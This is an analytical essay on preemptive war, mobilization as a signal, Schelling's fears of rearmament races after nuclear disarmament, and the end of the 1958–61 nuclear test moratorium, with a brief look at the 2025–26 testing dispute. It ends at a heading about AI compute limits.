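In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter looked through the interstate wars since 1816 for preemptive ones, meaning wars in which the attacker went to war mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three, which the Carnegie Council lists as the First World War, the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

Even this short list may be too long. *Striking First* describes 1967 as arguably the only unambiguous case in a century. If Lieber or Copeland is right that Germany wanted war in 1914, the First World War comes off the list.

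Lindley (2006) gives a higher figure in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. He estimates that 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. He used existing databases that label states as satisfied with the status quo or as wanting to change it, and counted the wars that a satisfied state began against a dissatisfied one. The databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he cannot separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. His estimate is compatible with Reiter's if most of the 23 were preventive.

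Both results suggest that governments rarely attack only because a rival seems about to attack. This makes war from sudden panic seem less likely, but it does not show that mobilization is safe. Mobilization can also provoke a preventive attack, and Reiter would not have counted those attacks or crises in which both sides were badly frightened but avoided war by luck.

### Mobilization as a signal

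Governments often mobilize to persuade a rival that they are serious. Calling men away from their jobs is expensive, so a government that was bluffing would be less willing to do it than to make a verbal threat. Economists call this a costly signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilization shows resolve because the government has to pay for it whatever happens, and that it also makes the government more likely to win a war and so less inclined to back down. The danger is that after both sides have mobilized, both may prefer fighting to giving way.

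*Mobilization Follies in International Relations* (Travlos 2019) summarizes the political scientist Ahmer Tarar's formal model of this danger. War is destructive, so there is normally some division of the disputed prize that both sides would prefer to fighting. The range of such divisions is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from war. If mobilization shifts the balance of power by more than that, the rival does better by fighting at once.

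Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would cost each of them 10, so the second state can expect 50 − 10 = 40 if it fights now. But the first state is mobilizing, which will raise its chance of winning to 75 percent. It could then expect 75 − 10 = 65 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving the second state with at most 35. The second state therefore attacks before the mobilization is complete. If mobilizing raised the first state's chance of winning only to 60 percent, the first state would accept no less than 50, and the second could wait and hope to keep up to 50.

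The first state could promise not to use its new strength, but it would have a strong incentive to break the promise later. Tarar sees a similar problem in mobilizations that proceed in stages, because a bargain reached at one stage may not hold at the next.

The statistical evidence partly supports these arguments. *The Effects of Different Types of Military Mobilization* (Lai 2004) distinguishes private mobilization, which a state hides to gain a military advantage, from public mobilization, which it displays for diplomatic effect. Using a standard catalog of international crises, Lai found that private mobilization makes war more likely. A state that mobilizes privately is usually committed to fighting, and its rival gets no warning that might lead it to compromise.

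Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, found that mobilizing makes a demand more likely to succeed. They attribute this to how mobilizing changes the local military balance rather than to the political penalty for backing down. If they are right, mobilization succeeds as a threat for the same reason it can provoke an attack in Tarar's model.

### States mobilize in crises that are already dangerous

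Travlos assembled 54 mobilizations that might have been for bargaining and did not lead to war, and 16 that did. The share that ended in war does not measure the risk that a mobilization leads to war, because he included every mobilization without a war that he could find in two datasets, while most of his wars came from a random sample. He also decided which mobilizations were for bargaining partly by how long they lasted before war broke out, so his cases cannot be used to show that slow mobilizations are safer.

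Even a complete list would mislead, because governments mobilize when they already fear war. In a hypothetical set of 300 crises, 200 are mild and 100 are grave. War follows 5 percent of the mild crises and 40 percent of the grave ones, whether or not anyone mobilizes. If states mobilize in 10 percent of the mild crises and 80 percent of the grave ones, war follows 33 percent of the crises with a mobilization and 8.5 percent of those without. Mobilization would appear to make war much more likely, although it causes none of the wars in this example.

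*Signaling or Safeguarding*, a Purdue University dissertation, gives a further reason to expect this pattern. Its model treats mobilization as a hedge as well as a signal, since a mobilized state will do better if deterrence fails. The hedge is more useful to governments that are more pessimistic about deterrence, so those that mobilize will tend to be those that expect to have to fight.

A related problem affects studies of threats. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) discusses data on crises in which a challenger has already made a threat. A challenger that knows its rival cares deeply about the issue usually makes no threat, and the few that do are unusually determined. A defender's resolve can therefore appear to have no effect in such data, even if it has prevented many other crises.

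Researchers can compare similar crises. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025), who analyzed all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019, account for each side's military capabilities, allies and domestic instability. But no dataset records how likely each government privately thought an attack was, which matters most here. Another weakness of Lai's result is that the record may omit secret mobilizations that ended quietly.

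### What separates the cases

Because the statistics cannot settle the matter, the details of the three crises are still useful, though three cases can only suggest an answer.

| Crisis | Advantage expected from striking first | Ability to stay mobilized | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912–13 | Small for both sides | Both managed four months | Mutual reductions, no deadline |
| 1967 | Very large, in the air | Israel for weeks, Egypt for much longer | American effort making little progress |
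| 2001–02 | Small, with Pakistan's army in place and both sides nuclear-armed | India managed ten months at high cost | Pakistani promises, through Washington |

In 1913 the two sides stepped back together, so neither had to admit defeat. In 1967 Nasser could have driven his tanks back across the canal as easily as Russia had sent its conscripts home, but he would have had to retreat alone and in public. The physical difficulty of reversing the preparations therefore does not distinguish the cases. Visibility and ambiguity do not distinguish them either, since the preparations in all three were visible and open to more than one reading.

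The clearest difference is that in 1967 Israel expected to gain a great deal by striking first and could not wait long. German generals believed the same about their own position in 1914. Waiting was also expensive for India in 2001–02, but India had little to gain from a sudden attack on a Pakistani army that was ready for it.

The hypothesis that a preparatory step is most dangerous when the rival would be harmed by not responding needs a correction. In 1967 Israel responded to Egypt's move by calling up its reserves, but it was still in danger because it could not keep them mobilized indefinitely. A rival needs a response that it can sustain for as long as the other side can sustain the threat.

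## Schelling's argument that a disarmed world would face mobilization races

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling described the predicament Israel would face a year later. He wrote that an enemy's preparations would force Israel, with its army of reservists, to choose between striking early and waiting to see whether both sides could stand down. Schelling saw this as a modern case of the danger Europe had faced in 1914. He thought the danger would remain even if states gave up their weapons, because a crisis could start a race to rebuild them.

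### From railways to bombers

Schelling opens his chapter on mutual alarm, which the blog Isegoria (2026) reprints, by describing how railways and army reserves together made mobilization hard and dangerous to stop. A country prepared for war by the same steps it would take to launch one, so its enemy saw the same thing either way. Geography made this worse. He argues that if a hundred miles of rough water had separated every country from its worst enemy, the same technology would have favored the country under attack, which could have sunk troopships at sea and used its own railways to meet anyone who landed.

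Schelling thought armaments themselves could cause an unwanted war in two ways. They could give an advantage to whoever struck first, and they could require preparations that were hard to reverse or left little time to decide. American bombers had both problems. An enemy could destroy them on the ground, so they had to take off on warning. Once in the air they used up fuel and tired their crews, and if recalled, they landed less ready for war than before they took off. A president who had launched them would know that his position was about to get worse. Schelling expected the same pressure from people in fallout shelters, who might sit there for two or three weeks without a war having started.

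The remedy was to build weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. A government with such weapons can safely wait when it is in doubt. By the mid-1960s Schelling thought the United States and the Soviet Union were much closer to solving the problem than they had been in 1960. They had made this progress by improving their weapons, so he wondered what would happen if they gave them up.

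### Rearming as mobilization

In his 1960 essay "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization", Schelling complained that almost everyone who favored arms control took a world without arms as its final goal, and that hardly anyone asked whether that goal was a good one. He thought the two superpowers had a common interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. They could pursue this interest even if they completely distrusted each other. He returned to the question of total disarmament in a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", and again in *Arms and Influence*.

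In the book, Schelling starts from the fact that nobody can make people forget how to build weapons. When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, the United States had almost none of the munitions its forces later used. This delayed its part in the war but did not prevent it, and before the war ended the country had invented and produced nuclear weapons. Schelling reasoned that a state in a disarmed world would be safe only if it could mobilize defenses, or the means to retaliate, faster than an enemy could mobilize the means to overcome them, and if the enemy knew this.

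If two disarmed nuclear powers came close to war, the side that expected to be first to build a few dozen megatons of bombs would also expect to dominate the other. It would use its first weapons on the other side's nuclear plants to stop it from catching up. Schelling compared these plants to the king in chess, because losing them would mean losing the war. An attacker might be able to destroy them with commandos or ordinary explosives instead of nuclear weapons. If one side's lead was obvious, it could send an ultimatum instead of attacking.

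Supporters of total disarmament often proposed an international force to prevent this. Schelling thought its hardest problem would be a major country that decided to rearm. He imagined an American party that campaigned on rearmament, won the election, denounced the agreement and started building weapons. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to bomb the United States in response. The force could instead invade quickly and secretly, but a force able to do that could also take over governments.

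He thought it would matter a great deal how a country rearmed. If a president announced a plan for weapons that could survive an attack but were poorly suited to starting one, other countries would have less reason to intervene than if he ordered a crash program to assemble bombs, crews and long-range aircraft. Rearming in calm times would also alarm them less than rearming in a crisis. So a government that wanted reconstitution without breakout could show this by what it chose to rebuild, at least if it had time to choose.

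In 1966 Schelling argued that a disarmed world could be more or less stable than an armed one, depending on whether states could safely be second to rearm. He therefore wanted any disarmament agreement to give its members what he called "stable equal readiness for rearmament". Members would have several standby plants in different places, so that no single attack could remove them all, and would find it easier to rebuild weapons for retaliation than for a first strike. Rebuilding would also take a long time. Schelling was not sure that this would deter anyone, since states would still want to win a longer race. But a small head start would count for less, and governments would have time to renegotiate.

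### The 2009 essay

The question returned in 2007, when the former American officials Henry Kissinger, William Perry, Sam Nunn and George Shultz called for a world without nuclear weapons. President Barack Obama endorsed the goal in April 2009. That autumn, Schelling (2009) objected in *A world without nuclear weapons?* that none of the supporters had explained why such a world would be safer.

Schelling thought the useful question was how many nuclear weapons a government could produce and how quickly, not whether its country "has" them. He gave the example of Switzerland, which did not really have an army but could have one the next day if it decided to. The United States had needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but he guessed that India, which had already built some, might need a few weeks or less.

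Schelling also expected governments to cheat. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, so inspectors would be unlikely to find it all. A responsible government would keep some plutonium for emergencies and assume that others had done the same. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others would then have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, with regular drills and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, and "the urge to preempt would dominate".

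This prediction is much firmer than the one in *Arms and Influence*, but the essay gives little new evidence for it. Schelling describes several ways a race might go, then admits that he does not know who is studying them. His prediction depends mainly on the claim about hidden plutonium. If every former nuclear power has some, all of them can rebuild within weeks, and the long delays he hoped for in 1966 are impossible. If inspectors could find most of it, his earlier, more cautious view would still hold.

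The essay is more useful on whether crisis preparations should be visible. Cold War strategists held the conflicting ideas that governments should hide their preparations to avoid alarming the enemy, and that they should make them so visible that an enemy could see when none were happening. Schelling thought the consensus was to have as little to mobilize as possible. For the same reason, he distrusted proposals to store warheads away from their missiles. Separate storage would slow a launch, but it would also let an enemy disable a missile by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them.

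### The argument in steps

Schelling never set out his argument as a list, but it comes to roughly this:

1. **Ability.** Disarmed states will still be able to build nuclear weapons.
2. **Planning.** Their governments will prepare to do so quickly, because each must assume that the others are preparing.
3. **Head start.** Whoever gets the first few weapons can coerce its rivals or stop them from catching up.
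4. **Enforcement.** Nobody can be relied on to stop a major power from rebuilding.
5. **Crisis.** When war seems possible, each government will see a serious risk that its rival is about to start.
6. **Conclusion.** In a crisis, therefore, states will be under strong pressure to rebuild first and to attack their rivals' facilities, even if none of them wanted a race.

None of the critics discussed here denies that the ability to build weapons would remain. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament* (2009), denies the enforcement premise and thinks the crisis premise leaves out how the ability to rebuild could discourage a rival from starting. Alex Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center, grants that governments would make plans, but denies the premises about the head start, enforcement and the crisis in *Freezer Burn,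 Part II* (2009). The historian Francis Gavin questions the history behind the crisis premise in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026).

### How fear alone can start a race

A race can start even though it leaves everyone worse off and each government knows this, as an invented game shows. In the game, two governments have agreed to give something up, such as nuclear weapons or the training of larger AI models. In a crisis, each must decide whether to wait or start rebuilding before it knows what the other has decided. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the government making the choice.

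| | Rival waits | Rival starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 |
| **Start** | 7 | 4 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. Each would wait if it were sure its rival would wait, because 10 is more than 7, but would start if it were sure its rival would start, because 4 is more than 0. Jervis was describing this kind of problem when he wrote that cooperation may bring disaster if others do not cooperate, even though it rewards everyone if they do.

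A government is rarely sure of either. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival is starting. If it waits, it can expect 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 10*p*. If it starts, it can expect 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 7 − 3*p*. Waiting is better when 10 − 10*p* is more than 7 − 3*p*, which is true when *p* is below 3/7, or about 43 percent.

Suppose that starting alone is worth 9 instead of 7, because a head start has become more valuable. Both governments still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome. But a government that starts can expect 9 − 5*p*, so waiting is better only while *p* is below 20 percent. A technical change that makes a head start more useful can therefore make a race more likely even if neither government becomes more aggressive.

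Fear is enough to start the race. In the original game, suppose each government wrongly believes there is an even chance that the other is starting. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 5 and starting has one of 5.5, so both start, and each gets 4 instead of the 10 it would have got if both had waited. Each will then have seen the other start, which is good evidence that it was right to be afraid.

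The fear need not be about the rival's aims. Suppose both governments accept these estimates for a government in their position: a 25 percent chance that it is determined to rebuild whatever happens, a 30 percent chance that it prefers restraint but values starting alone at 9, and a 45 percent chance that it prefers restraint and values starting alone at 7.

A government that values starting alone at 9 can tolerate at most a 20 percent risk that its rival will start. The risk is at least 25 percent, so the government starts. A government that values starting alone at 7 could tolerate 25 percent, but it must add the 30 percent chance that its rival is one of the nervous governments that value starting alone at 9. The total risk is then 55 percent, above its limit of 43 percent, so this government starts too. A race is now certain, although each government thinks it 75 percent likely that the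 other prefers restraint.

If the chance of facing a government determined to rebuild its weapons were 15 percent instead of 25, the nervous governments could wait, and so could everyone else. A modest rise in suspicion can therefore turn a 15 percent risk of facing a government that rebuilds into a certainty. This may be why Schelling worried so much about rumors and ambiguous evidence in a disarmed world.

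Both governments in the game choose once and at the same moment, whereas real governments can often watch for a while and then respond. James Fearon's *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) models many rounds. In each round, two states decide whether to build a unit of arms and then whether to attack. In the simplest version, an attacker needs a certain multiple of the defender's arms to win. If the states are patient and value conquest enough, they keep building until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other can respond.

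If an attacker needs twice the defender's arms to win, the states stop arming at two units each, because three units cannot defeat two. If it needs three times as many, they stop at one unit each. They never stop at zero, because any number of weapons is enough to defeat an unarmed state. In a version of the model where victory is probabilistic, states that are worse at noticing a breakout need more arms before they can safely stop.

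This supports Schelling's premise about the head start and his view that a small arsenal on each side can be safer than none. But Fearon's model has no treaty, no inspectors and no punishment for the state that builds first, and Schelling's critics mostly rely on those three things.

### Would states that had agreed to disarm still rush?

Bollfrass argues that Schelling imagines Cold War governments in a disarmed world they would never have created. The major powers would have given up nuclear weapons only after deciding that the weapons were of little use. They would also have settled their main quarrels and set up a strong system for enforcing the agreement, with a swift conventional response to any violation. In a crisis they would therefore be less tempted to rebuild their arsenals and less afraid that others might.

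In the game, this lowers both the perceived chance that the rival is starting and the value of starting alone. If punishment reduced the value of starting alone from 7 to 4, governments would wait as long as they put the chance that the rival was starting below 60 percent.

Some of this is persuasive, because looking only at what states could do, without asking how they came to disarm, makes a race look more likely than it would be. But governments might disarm for reasons that have little to do with the weapons' usefulness in war. Sagan lists fear of accidents and of nuclear terrorism among the motives for supporting disarmament. The governments that signed the agreement would also eventually lose power, and Schelling asked in both 1966 and 2009 what would happen if a political party campaigned to leave the agreement.

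Bollfrass replies that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. If he is right, most of the countries on Schelling's list would be slower to rebuild than Schelling feared, but the two most important rivals might still rebuild quickly.

Sagan argues that enforcement would improve in a disarmed world. Today, he says, some leaders worry little about the spread of nuclear weapons because they trust their own arsenals to deter any new nuclear state. Without those arsenals, even a little cheating would threaten the major powers, so they would be more willing to act together against it. He admits that each would still be tempted to leave enforcement to the others.

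Enforcement works best against a small or medium-sized violator. Against the United States, Russia or China, sanctions would be slow, and an invasion could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent. A government alarmed enough to punish a violation might also be alarmed enough to start rebuilding its own weapons without waiting for the others. Sagan has shown that governments would want to enforce the agreement, but not that they could enforce it against one another.

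Agreed rules for rearmament might help. In a 2012 Brookings text, Michael O'Hanlon argues that any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should include clear rules on how major powers might rearm if someone else violates it. A government that followed the rules could then respond without itself seeming to abandon the treaty. Schelling suggested a similar "rearmament agreement" for a crisis that had already begun, under which all sides would build small deterrent forces and keep the inspectors in place. He offered the idea tentatively, emphasizing the words "just might".

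Bollfrass also denies that a handful of bombs could decide a war. He draws on the writer Ward Wilson, who argues that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the Confederacy gave up only when its armies were surrounded. This is a reasonable objection to Schelling's idea that the first state to rearm could demand surrender. It applies much less to his other scenario, in which that state uses its first bombs on its rival's nuclear plants.

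Schelling's own account of nuclear history partly supports his critics. He counted about eight wars in which one side had nuclear weapons and did not use them, and he attributed this restraint to a powerful taboo. He did not explain why the taboo would fail in a disarmed world. However, few of those wars threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed side, as a war between major powers might.

Gavin objects that Schelling and his colleagues based their fear of accidental war on a distorted account of the July 1914 crisis, much like the "war by timetable" version. If politics mattered more than schedules, the way to prevent a rearmament race is to settle the disputes that would make a country want to rearm. Schelling would then have given too much attention to lead times and the location of plants.

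The historical criticism is largely right, but Schelling's argument about disarmament requires only that leaders think waiting is dangerous, as several German leaders did, and not that nobody wants war. Political quarrels and military schedules also interact. Two governments with no quarrel would have no crisis in which to race, but two with a moderate quarrel might avoid war if they had months to respond and not if they had days.

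Gavin also points out that Schelling sometimes recommended creating the risks he warned about. In a 1961 memorandum for President John F. Kennedy on the Berlin crisis, Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to raise the risk facing the Soviet Union, not to win battles. A disarmed government could similarly start rebuilding its weapons openly, as a threat. Its rival would then respond out of fear, but fear would not have started the race.

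### The ability to rebuild as a deterrent

Sagan argues that nuclear deterrence would survive disarmament in a weaker form, because a state may see no point in rebuilding its weapons if it knows that its rivals will rebuild theirs as soon as it does. Schelling had considered this possibility. He wrote that former nuclear powers might make it known that they would respond promptly to any sign of rearmament, but that their response might be to rush to build a weapon and use it on the enemy's facilities.

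Sagan quotes the British defense official Michael Quinlan, who thought relying on such "weaponless deterrence" was imprudent because it assumed "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan replies that a world of many nuclear arsenals requires even more wisdom, and that a failure of wisdom would do less damage in a disarmed world. His point about damage is fair, but it does not rebut Schelling's claim that failures would be more frequent.

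Sagan and Schelling describe two effects of the same ability. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the second state to start can catch up before the first can use its lead. If it can catch up completely, starting alone and being caught waiting both lead to the outcome where both have started, worth 4, so waiting is never the worse choice, however frightened a government is. If it can catch up only partly, so that being caught waiting is worth 3 instead of 0 and starting alone is still worth 7, the limit rises from 43 to 75 percent.

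A state needs early warning to catch up with a rival, so Sagan wants monitoring good enough that no state could begin rebuilding without others seeing it. The state catching up also needs facilities that will survive long enough to be used, which is why Schelling wanted to spread them out and duplicate them.

He thought the informal pause in nuclear testing in 1960 was already an example of this kind of deterrence. Neither side had signed anything, but each would probably have resumed testing if the other did so first. Schelling thought such an arrangement might last for some time.

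## The end of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961

In November 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union informally paused nuclear testing while they negotiated a treaty. Schelling thought the pause might last for some time. Both countries kept their arsenals, their laboratories and much of what they needed to resume testing. The pause lasted 34 months, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after months of preparation.

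### A pause that nobody signed

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from 31 October, when talks were due to open in Geneva, provided the Soviet Union did not resume its own. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985) is the most detailed history of what followed. William Ogle ran weapons tests for the Los Alamos laboratory and died before finishing the book, which four colleagues completed. All of them believed strongly in testing, but Ogle had interviewed more than 70 participants and collected documents from the time.

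Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, accepted the date for the talks but not the moratorium, and Soviet tests continued until 3 November. Eisenhower (1958) objected to these tests in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, but the United States kept its pledge.

The moratorium's terms loosened over time. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American pledge by two months, to the end of the year. Britain did the same, and the Soviet Union announced that it would not test until another country did, as *Time* reported. On 29 December, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) let the pledge expire. The United States now considered itself "free to resume" testing and promised only to announce any resumption in advance. By the next day, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission (1959), which developed and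 tested American bombs, were drafting a reply to people who had asked how ready the country was to test.

France had not pledged to stop testing, and by April 1961 it had exploded four bombs in the Sahara. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, accused the United States and Britain of dragging out the talks so that their ally could test, and warned that more French explosions might compel the Soviet Union to resume. The complaint was convenient for the Soviet Union, but a country does have reason to worry when an agreement leaves out the other side's ally.

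### Both sides wanted to go second

By 1961 many people in both governments expected the pause to end. In February the American Joint Chiefs of Staff advised the new president, John F. Kennedy, to resume testing if sixty more days of talks produced no agreement. In a July poll, Americans favored resuming by more than two to one. A scientific panel told Kennedy in August that the Soviets could have been testing in secret, that nobody had evidence either way, and that the United States had no urgent technical need to test. Even so, Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he did not expect to delay testing much beyond the new year.

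Khrushchev told Kennedy's disarmament adviser, John McCloy, in late July that Soviet scientists were pressing him to let them test a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had cheered them up by telling them that the Americans would resume testing first, which would free them to try it. American intelligence analysts similarly thought, in the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), dated 7 September, that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to test first and take the blame. When it had not done so by July or August, the Soviets had to decide whether to go ahead without that excuse.

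In July 1914 several governments had feared mobilizing even a day late. In 1961 each side saw an advantage in testing second, because the first to test would anger world opinion and gain little militarily from a short lead. This probably helps explain how such a loose moratorium lasted nearly three years.

### What each side prepared, and what the other saw

In May 1961 General Austin Betts, who oversaw weapons work at the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that disclosure of test preparations might suggest the United States was not negotiating seriously. The commission allowed limited work in Nevada involving as few people as possible. Managers charged tunnel work to Vela Uniform, a research program on detecting underground tests.

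The secrecy failed in July, when reporters toured the site and wrote that the tunnels were for nuclear tests. The physicist Norman Ramsey, who advised the commission, thought that digging openly would not harm the Geneva talks because it would only show that the Americans were serious. But Betts told the laboratories to do nothing more that the press might notice, so when the Soviets announced their tests, the commission still had not bought the cables it needed to measure its own explosions.

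Soviet preparations were much larger. The CIA estimated that Soviet leaders decided to test in late July, but that crews had been readying the test sites "for many months" in case the order came. Like Russia's preparatory period in 1914, this work shortened the time needed to act without committing the government to act.

American leaders acted on little of the warning they had. Intelligence analysts had last assessed in April whether the Soviets might be testing in secret. On 28 August Soviet authorities warned aircraft to stay out of an area over Siberia, a sign that they were about to test in the atmosphere. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Washington had learned of the announcement beforehand through intelligence channels, and the White House released a reply about two hours after the broadcast.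 Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, whom Ogle quotes, called the president's first reaction unprintable. Kennedy was angry at the Soviets for deceiving him and at himself for believing them.

By the American count, the Soviet Union then exploded 45 bombs in 65 days. Fourteen had yields above a megaton, and one was the largest ever exploded.

The Soviet government defended its decision by citing Western military measures in Berlin, French tests and alleged American plans to test a "neutron bomb", according to the CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961). The Soviets also claimed that the United States was about to test underground, which the work in Nevada partly supported. But if Soviet crews had been at work for many months by late July, they had probably started before the American effort picked up in May.

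The CIA's analysts put more weight on Soviet technical needs and on Berlin, where Khrushchev was trying to force the Western powers to accept a change in the city's status. Although they were guessing at Soviet motives within days of the event, their explanation fits the general finding of *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) that pressure to test had built up on both sides. American preparations may have given the Soviets a pretext for ending the moratorium, but they probably did not cause its end.

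### Two weeks underground, eight months in the air

For two days after the announcement, until the first Soviet explosion, the United States could have tried to test first. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, wrote on 1 September that it would be "a national blunder of the first magnitude" to let the Soviets trap the country into doing so. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, after two more Soviet explosions.

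Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, told Kennedy that the United States had been ahead in the propaganda battle. Kennedy replied, "I don't hear of any windows broken because of the Soviet decision." He feared that doing nothing would make him look weak. The first American test took place underground about two weeks after the first Soviet one. It was largely a gesture, since Betts had told the laboratories that keeping to the schedule mattered more than what they could measure.

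Testing in the atmosphere took much longer to resume. On 2 March 1962 Kennedy announced that it would begin in late April unless the Soviets signed a treaty with inspections, as NZPA-Reuter's *"Test Or Treaty" Offer* reported. He gave the final order on 24 April, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began.

Nevada could respond quickly because research on nuclear rockets, the detection of underground tests and the use of nuclear explosions for civil engineering had kept miners, contractors and instrument crews employed there. This work had also left eight or ten sites where the laboratories could set off a full-sized bomb underground.

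Atmospheric tests of large bombs required ships, aircraft and a base on a Pacific island. The United States had dismantled most of its Pacific test facilities, partly because officials had become convinced that no government would let them test in the atmosphere again. On 30 June 1961, two months before the moratorium ended, it dissolved the military task force that had run the Pacific tests.

Officials estimated in September that they would need at least three months to prepare a test of a large bomb overseas. Much of the remaining delay was probably political, because Kennedy was reluctant to add to radioactive fallout and still hoped for a treaty. As with the German railways in 1914, the length of the delay alone is therefore weak evidence of the physical limit.

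### Why the tests did not lead to war

On 31 August the White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "atomic blackmail", but added that the American stockpile was wholly adequate for the country's defense. Even after a successful test, factories still have to build the bomb and the armed forces have to put it into service. The CIA's analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs could change the strength of Soviet forces within the next few months.

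The United States therefore had a long response window, and its existing weapons could deter an attack in the meantime. It could also resume its own tests. The Soviet resumption of testing was reconstitution without breakout, because no test series could give the Soviet Union a decisive lead. In the disarmed world where Schelling expected races to rearm, the first few bombs might have provided such a lead.

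Some officials in Washington became more worried as they studied the results. Time's *The Grimmest Meeting* described reports to Kennedy that the Soviets had made "giant strides" in large thermonuclear weapons and were ahead in missile defense, where the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests of its own. A working missile defense could have weakened the American threat to retaliate. But it would have taken years to build, so the United States had time to run its own tests and did not have a reason to attack.

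The Soviet tests still came during a dangerous crisis over Berlin. Analysts expected Khrushchev to follow them with more threats, possibly including troop deployments along the roads into the city. Peace that autumn depended on how both governments handled Berlin as well as on the slow military effect of testing.

### A standing readiness to resume

The US government concluded that it should never again stop testing without a treaty or without being ready to resume. In January 1963, Kennedy suspended underground tests during a round of talks. He said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that the country could resume at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium.

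That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff asked to keep the ability to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The administration promised four safeguards: a vigorous underground program, strong laboratories, readiness to resume the banned tests, and better monitoring of other countries. The third became known as Safeguard C.

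To carry out the safeguard, the Air Force set up a special wing in New Mexico. The wing had bombers to drop test weapons and other aircraft to measure the explosions and collect debris, and its crews rehearsed with scientists from the laboratories. The effort lapsed in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Gerald Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Kennedy had foreseen the difficulty in 1962, when he said that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, and that his administration had found this "impossible of execution".

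Readiness helped the treaty pass the Senate. In the debate, printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, one speaker cited the president's assurance about readiness to answer senators who feared that the Soviets would break their word. The evidence that readiness kept the treaty in force afterwards is weaker. By 1985, according to Ogle's editors, nearly all the people with relevant experience had gone, yet neither superpower had returned to atmospheric testing. Legal underground tests probably did more to preserve the ban, because they let weapons designers on both sides continue most of their work.

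Safeguard C also gave the Soviets little reason for alarm. The United States had announced it openly, and a new atmospheric test series would have been obvious at once and slow to change the military balance. Suspicion persisted in Washington because officials remembered 1961. In his foreword to Ogle's book, the physicist John Foster noted that the Reagan administration had just rejected a Soviet proposal to pause underground tests, then quoted Kennedy's remark about the Soviets that "if they fool us twice, it is our fault". Foster was not a neutral judge, since he had wanted Kennedy to resume testing even before the Soviets did, but many American officials had learned the same lesson.

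### The dispute since October 2025

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear test explosions, but it has never entered into force. The United States and Russia have instead relied on voluntary moratoriums, as they did in 1958.

On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Energy Department tests warheads. Some people took the order to mean nuclear explosions and others took it to mean missile test flights, and later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the question. The experts consulted for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and use the chance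 to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

The Russian president, Vladimir Putin, replied on 5 November 2025 that Russia did not plan to depart from its obligations under the 1996 treaty but would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty carried out a full test. In July 2026 the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported that Moscow considered new American statements about possible tests an alarming signal. On 24 September the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). She described it as an order to begin preparing for nuclear tests, a more definite interpretation than any Trump's own officials had given in the first days.

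As of that statement, the moratorium was still in place. Russia had responded to the American order by warning what it would do if the United States tested, and each government still maintained that it would not test first. The Soviet Union had made a similar promise in 1959 and kept it for two years.

Such promises also depend on agreement about who has already tested. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported on 1 October that the United States had set off ordinary explosives underground to learn how to recognize a "decoupled" nuclear test, one in a cavity that muffles the shock. China is allegedly conducting such tests in secret. If the United States decided the allegation was true, it could carry out a nuclear test and call it a response. Russia would see that test as an American violation and feel entitled to respond.

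## Moving compute back to training under an AI limit

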